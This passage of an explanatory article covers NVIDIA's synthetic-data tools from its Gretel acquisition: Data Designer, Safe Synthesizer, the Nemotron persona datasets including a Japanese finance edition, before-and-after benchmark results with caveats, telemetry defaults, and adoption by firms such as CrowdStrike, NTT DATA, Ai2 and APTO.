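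They also put the tool's total output at about 10 trillion tokens across research and commercial projects. Three months earlier, Greco had put the number of tokens "processed" at more than 2.5 trillion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the datasets with published sizes total a few hundred billion tokens at most. The rest could include drafts rejected in later checks and newer projects, such as a pre-training collection in 22 Indian languages that NVIDIA's *Dev Notes* dates to September 2026.

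### Did the data make the models better?

NVIDIA's models scored higher, sometimes much higher, after training on data from the tool. The table combines results from Greco and colleagues with two results from Greco's slides, one for tool use and one for web research.

| Skill and test | Synthetic examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a JSON format (JSONSchemaBench) | 9,949 | 80.2% | 86.9% |
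| Following five data formats (StructEval-Text) | The same 9,949 | 64.5% | 72.1% |
| Querying databases (BIRD) | 96,500 | 26.8% | 41.8% |
| Using software tools over several turns | 2 million | 2.5% | 27% |
| Researching questions on the web (BrowseComp) | 7,000 | 0% | 31.3% |
| Answering questions on long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) | 11.4 million | 26.3% | 59.0% |

Some of these before-and-after comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because other things changed too. The long-document score rose over several rounds of new data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). The web research result looks even less certain. Greco attributes the whole rise to 7,000 examples, but the later paper doesn't repeat the score and says only that NVIDIA included the examples in Super's fine-tuning.

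The results on data formats are more informative because the task is narrow. Other software often has to read a model's output, and one misplaced bracket can make that software fail. NVIDIA's model had been producing invalid output up to 35% of the time, according to the company's *Structured Outputs for Nemotron*. Each training example gave the model a different format to follow, and a program checked the answer.

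All the published examples use JSON, a common format for exchanging data, but the model improved at other formats too. Its score on XML rose from 44% to 49.5%, and its score on TOML, a format for settings files, rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. The model therefore seems to have learned something general about following a specification, though it was still poor at TOML.

NVIDIA's best comparison is for RQA, the science questions. To make them, NVIDIA selected about 14 million advanced science documents from the web, rotating through subjects so that medicine, which was overrepresented, didn't dominate. An LLM wrote a difficult question inspired by a passage. The same LLM then answered the question without seeing the passage, and NVIDIA kept both the reasoning and the answer.

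The researchers continued pre-training a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters for 18,000 steps. In some runs they replaced 4% or 8% of the data, mostly good web text, with RQA. NVIDIA's *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer* reports that the models trained on RQA did better in science, mathematics and programming. Greco gives gains of three to five percentage points for the tool's science data, probably from this experiment.

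This is good evidence that the data is useful, but weaker evidence that Data Designer is. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese LLM about 30 times the size of the model being trained, wrote RQA, so the smaller model was partly learning to imitate a stronger one. Sending Qwen the same prompts from a homemade script would presumably have produced much the same data. Data Designer reduces the work involved and provides a recipe that another team can rerun.

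*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a similar test for law, in which adding synthetic legal data to Nano's pre-training raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Greco and colleagues don't list the legal data among the tool's projects, so this result is stronger evidence for synthetic data in general than for Gretel's technology.

A smaller project addressed the Nemotron models' sensitivity to how instructions were worded. Early models could score up to 15 percentage points higher or lower on identical questions depending on the wording. NVIDIA used Data Designer to write many versions of the instructions and trained Nano on a mixture of 75% varied and 25% standard wording. The variation in scores fell by about half.

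### A million invented Japanese people

The tool's best-known public datasets consist of personas, which are short descriptions of people who don't exist. The "6M personas" in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) describe 1 million people, with six personas for each, covering subjects such as their work, travel and taste in food.

NVIDIA builds each one in four stages, according to NVIDIA. The first two use random sampling and the last two use LLMs.

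For each invented person, the software draws scores for five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A score from 45 to 54 counts as "average" and one of 65 or more as "very high", so about 38% of the invented people are average on a given trait and about 7% are very high. If the five scores are independent, fewer than one person in 100 is average on all five traits.

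**Demographics.** The software then needs a realistic combination of age, sex, education, occupation and home. It can't simply look up how common each combination is. With 2 sexes, 80 ages, 7 levels of education, 1,500 occupations and 47 prefectures, there would be about 79 million of them, far more than official tables cover. NVIDIA instead uses a probabilistic graphical model, which breaks the problem into smaller pieces that the statistics do cover. A simplified version is:

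P(age, sex, education, occupation) = P(age, sex) × P(education | age, sex) × P(occupation | age, sex, education)

The vertical bar means "given". The software might draw a 58-year-old woman, then choose her education from the rates for women of that age, and then her occupation from the rates for women of that age and education.

**Background.** An LLM receives this profile, with the personality scores turned into sentences, and writes about the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.

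A second request turns everything into the finished persona descriptions. For the Japanese set, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write the text.

Developers use the personas as seed data to make an LLM's output more varied. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on conversations in which one LLM played a customer with a given persona and another played the assistant. It also used personas to vary logic problems, and joined many of these problems into very long training texts.

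On 10 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a finance edition at an event in Tokyo. It has the same 1 million people but nine descriptions of each, making 9 million personas, according to FinWave Japan's *NVIDIA、日本語AI向け合成データセット2種を公開、金融領域のペルソナ900万件に* (2026). It adds information such as income, assets and attitudes to saving and investing. Mizuho, Tokio Marine and other financial companies advised on the design and reviewed drafts but supplied no customer data.

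A Japanese bank could use these personas to test a chatbot on a wide range of customers. FinWave Japan also lists market research as a use, which seems riskier. The statistics can make the invented customers realistic in age and occupation, but an LLM wrote their feelings about money, so their answers to questions about a new savings account would mostly reflect the LLM.

NVIDIA announced a second Japanese dataset on the same day, for training software to find personally identifiable information. It contains about 100,000 invented documents of 43 kinds, including medical certificates and loan papers, with every name, address and account number labelled. A company could use it to build a filter that hides customers' details before an LLM reads their letters, but NVIDIA did not release a finished filter with the data.

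### Which datasets did the Gretel team make?

The clearest case is the database-query set, because Van Segbroeck co-wrote the account of how NVIDIA built it. He is also a named creator of the Belgian personas. The first American personas are strongly linked to Gretel too, since NVIDIA made them with Gretel's software less than three months after the purchase became public.

The documents credit RQA, InfiniByte and the data-format examples to the tool or the team behind it. Former Gretel staff help lead that team, so they were probably involved, but NVIDIA's reports don't separate their work from other employees' work. The Japanese finance personas are mainly an example of other people using the tool. NVIDIA led that project, but Elith, a startup from a University of Tokyo laboratory, built the pipeline and generated the data.

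### How open are the tools?

Data Designer is open in most ways that matter to a developer. It works with models from OpenAI, models on a company's own computers, and models available through the marketplace OpenRouter, which one of NVIDIA's own tutorials uses. Its design doesn't require users to buy NVIDIA's chips, although many of those models run on them anyway.

The software sends NVIDIA the names of the models used and the number of tokens going in and out, unless the user switches this off. It sends no information about the user or device. NVIDIA can see from these reports which models developers prefer for generating data.

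Safe Synthesizer is more restrictive. Anyone can read and change the code, but training the model or generating a table requires Linux and an NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA recommends an A100 with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Because of the GPU requirement, Safe Synthesizer could help NVIDIA sell chips more directly than the other half of Gretel's technology.

The usage data it shares by default is also more detailed, including the number of records, the settings, the type of GPU and the final quality and privacy scores. None of this contains patients' details, but a hospital should decide before starting whether to share it. Sharing can be turned off with one setting.

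The datasets are mostly open as well. NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* says the company has released more than 10 trillion pre-training tokens. The Japanese personas on Hugging Face are licensed for commercial use with attribution, while the copy in NVIDIA's catalogue is under the company's own dataset licence. The 2025 release left out the finance and healthcare descriptions, which NVIDIA invited companies to ask about. NVIDIA has since published the finance descriptions for Japan.

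### Who else uses them?

Adoption figures are incomplete. In mid-January 2026, three months after it was created, Data Designer's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had 632 stars (user bookmarks) and 51 copies that developers had made to work on. Those numbers are modest next to the 150,000 developers Gretel had claimed, though they measure very different things. By August 2026, the persona datasets covered ten regions and had 410,000 downloads, which may include repeat downloads by the same user. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published comparable figures for Safe Synthesizer.

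Several organisations have described what they did with the software or its data:

- **CrowdStrike**, a security company, had real database queries written by its analysts but no plain-English requests to go with them. It removed sensitive details and used Data Designer to write the requests. A model fine-tuned on the pairs produced valid queries 96% of the time, against 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both got only about half marks for matching the intended meaning.
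- **NTT DATA**, a Japanese technology company, used the personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, or about 300 for each original. Its model's accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.
- **Ai2**, a non-profit research institute, used the American personas to generate about 220,000 instructions for each fine-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models.
- **APTO** used the Japanese personas to test whether a model would give harmful answers to elderly users. After safety training, the number of successful attacks fell from six in 100 to none.

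The developers of the German-English model used data made with Data Designer, the software NVIDIA bought with Gretel, but may not have used the software itself. They trained on NVIDIA's specialised collection five times, and it made up 5.9% of their training mixture. Data Designer had produced about a fifth of that collection, or roughly 1% of the model's training data.

Gretel's best-known customers, such as EY and the US Department of Justice, don't appear in Greco and colleagues' case studies. They may be using the new tools privately, or they may have moved to another supplier.
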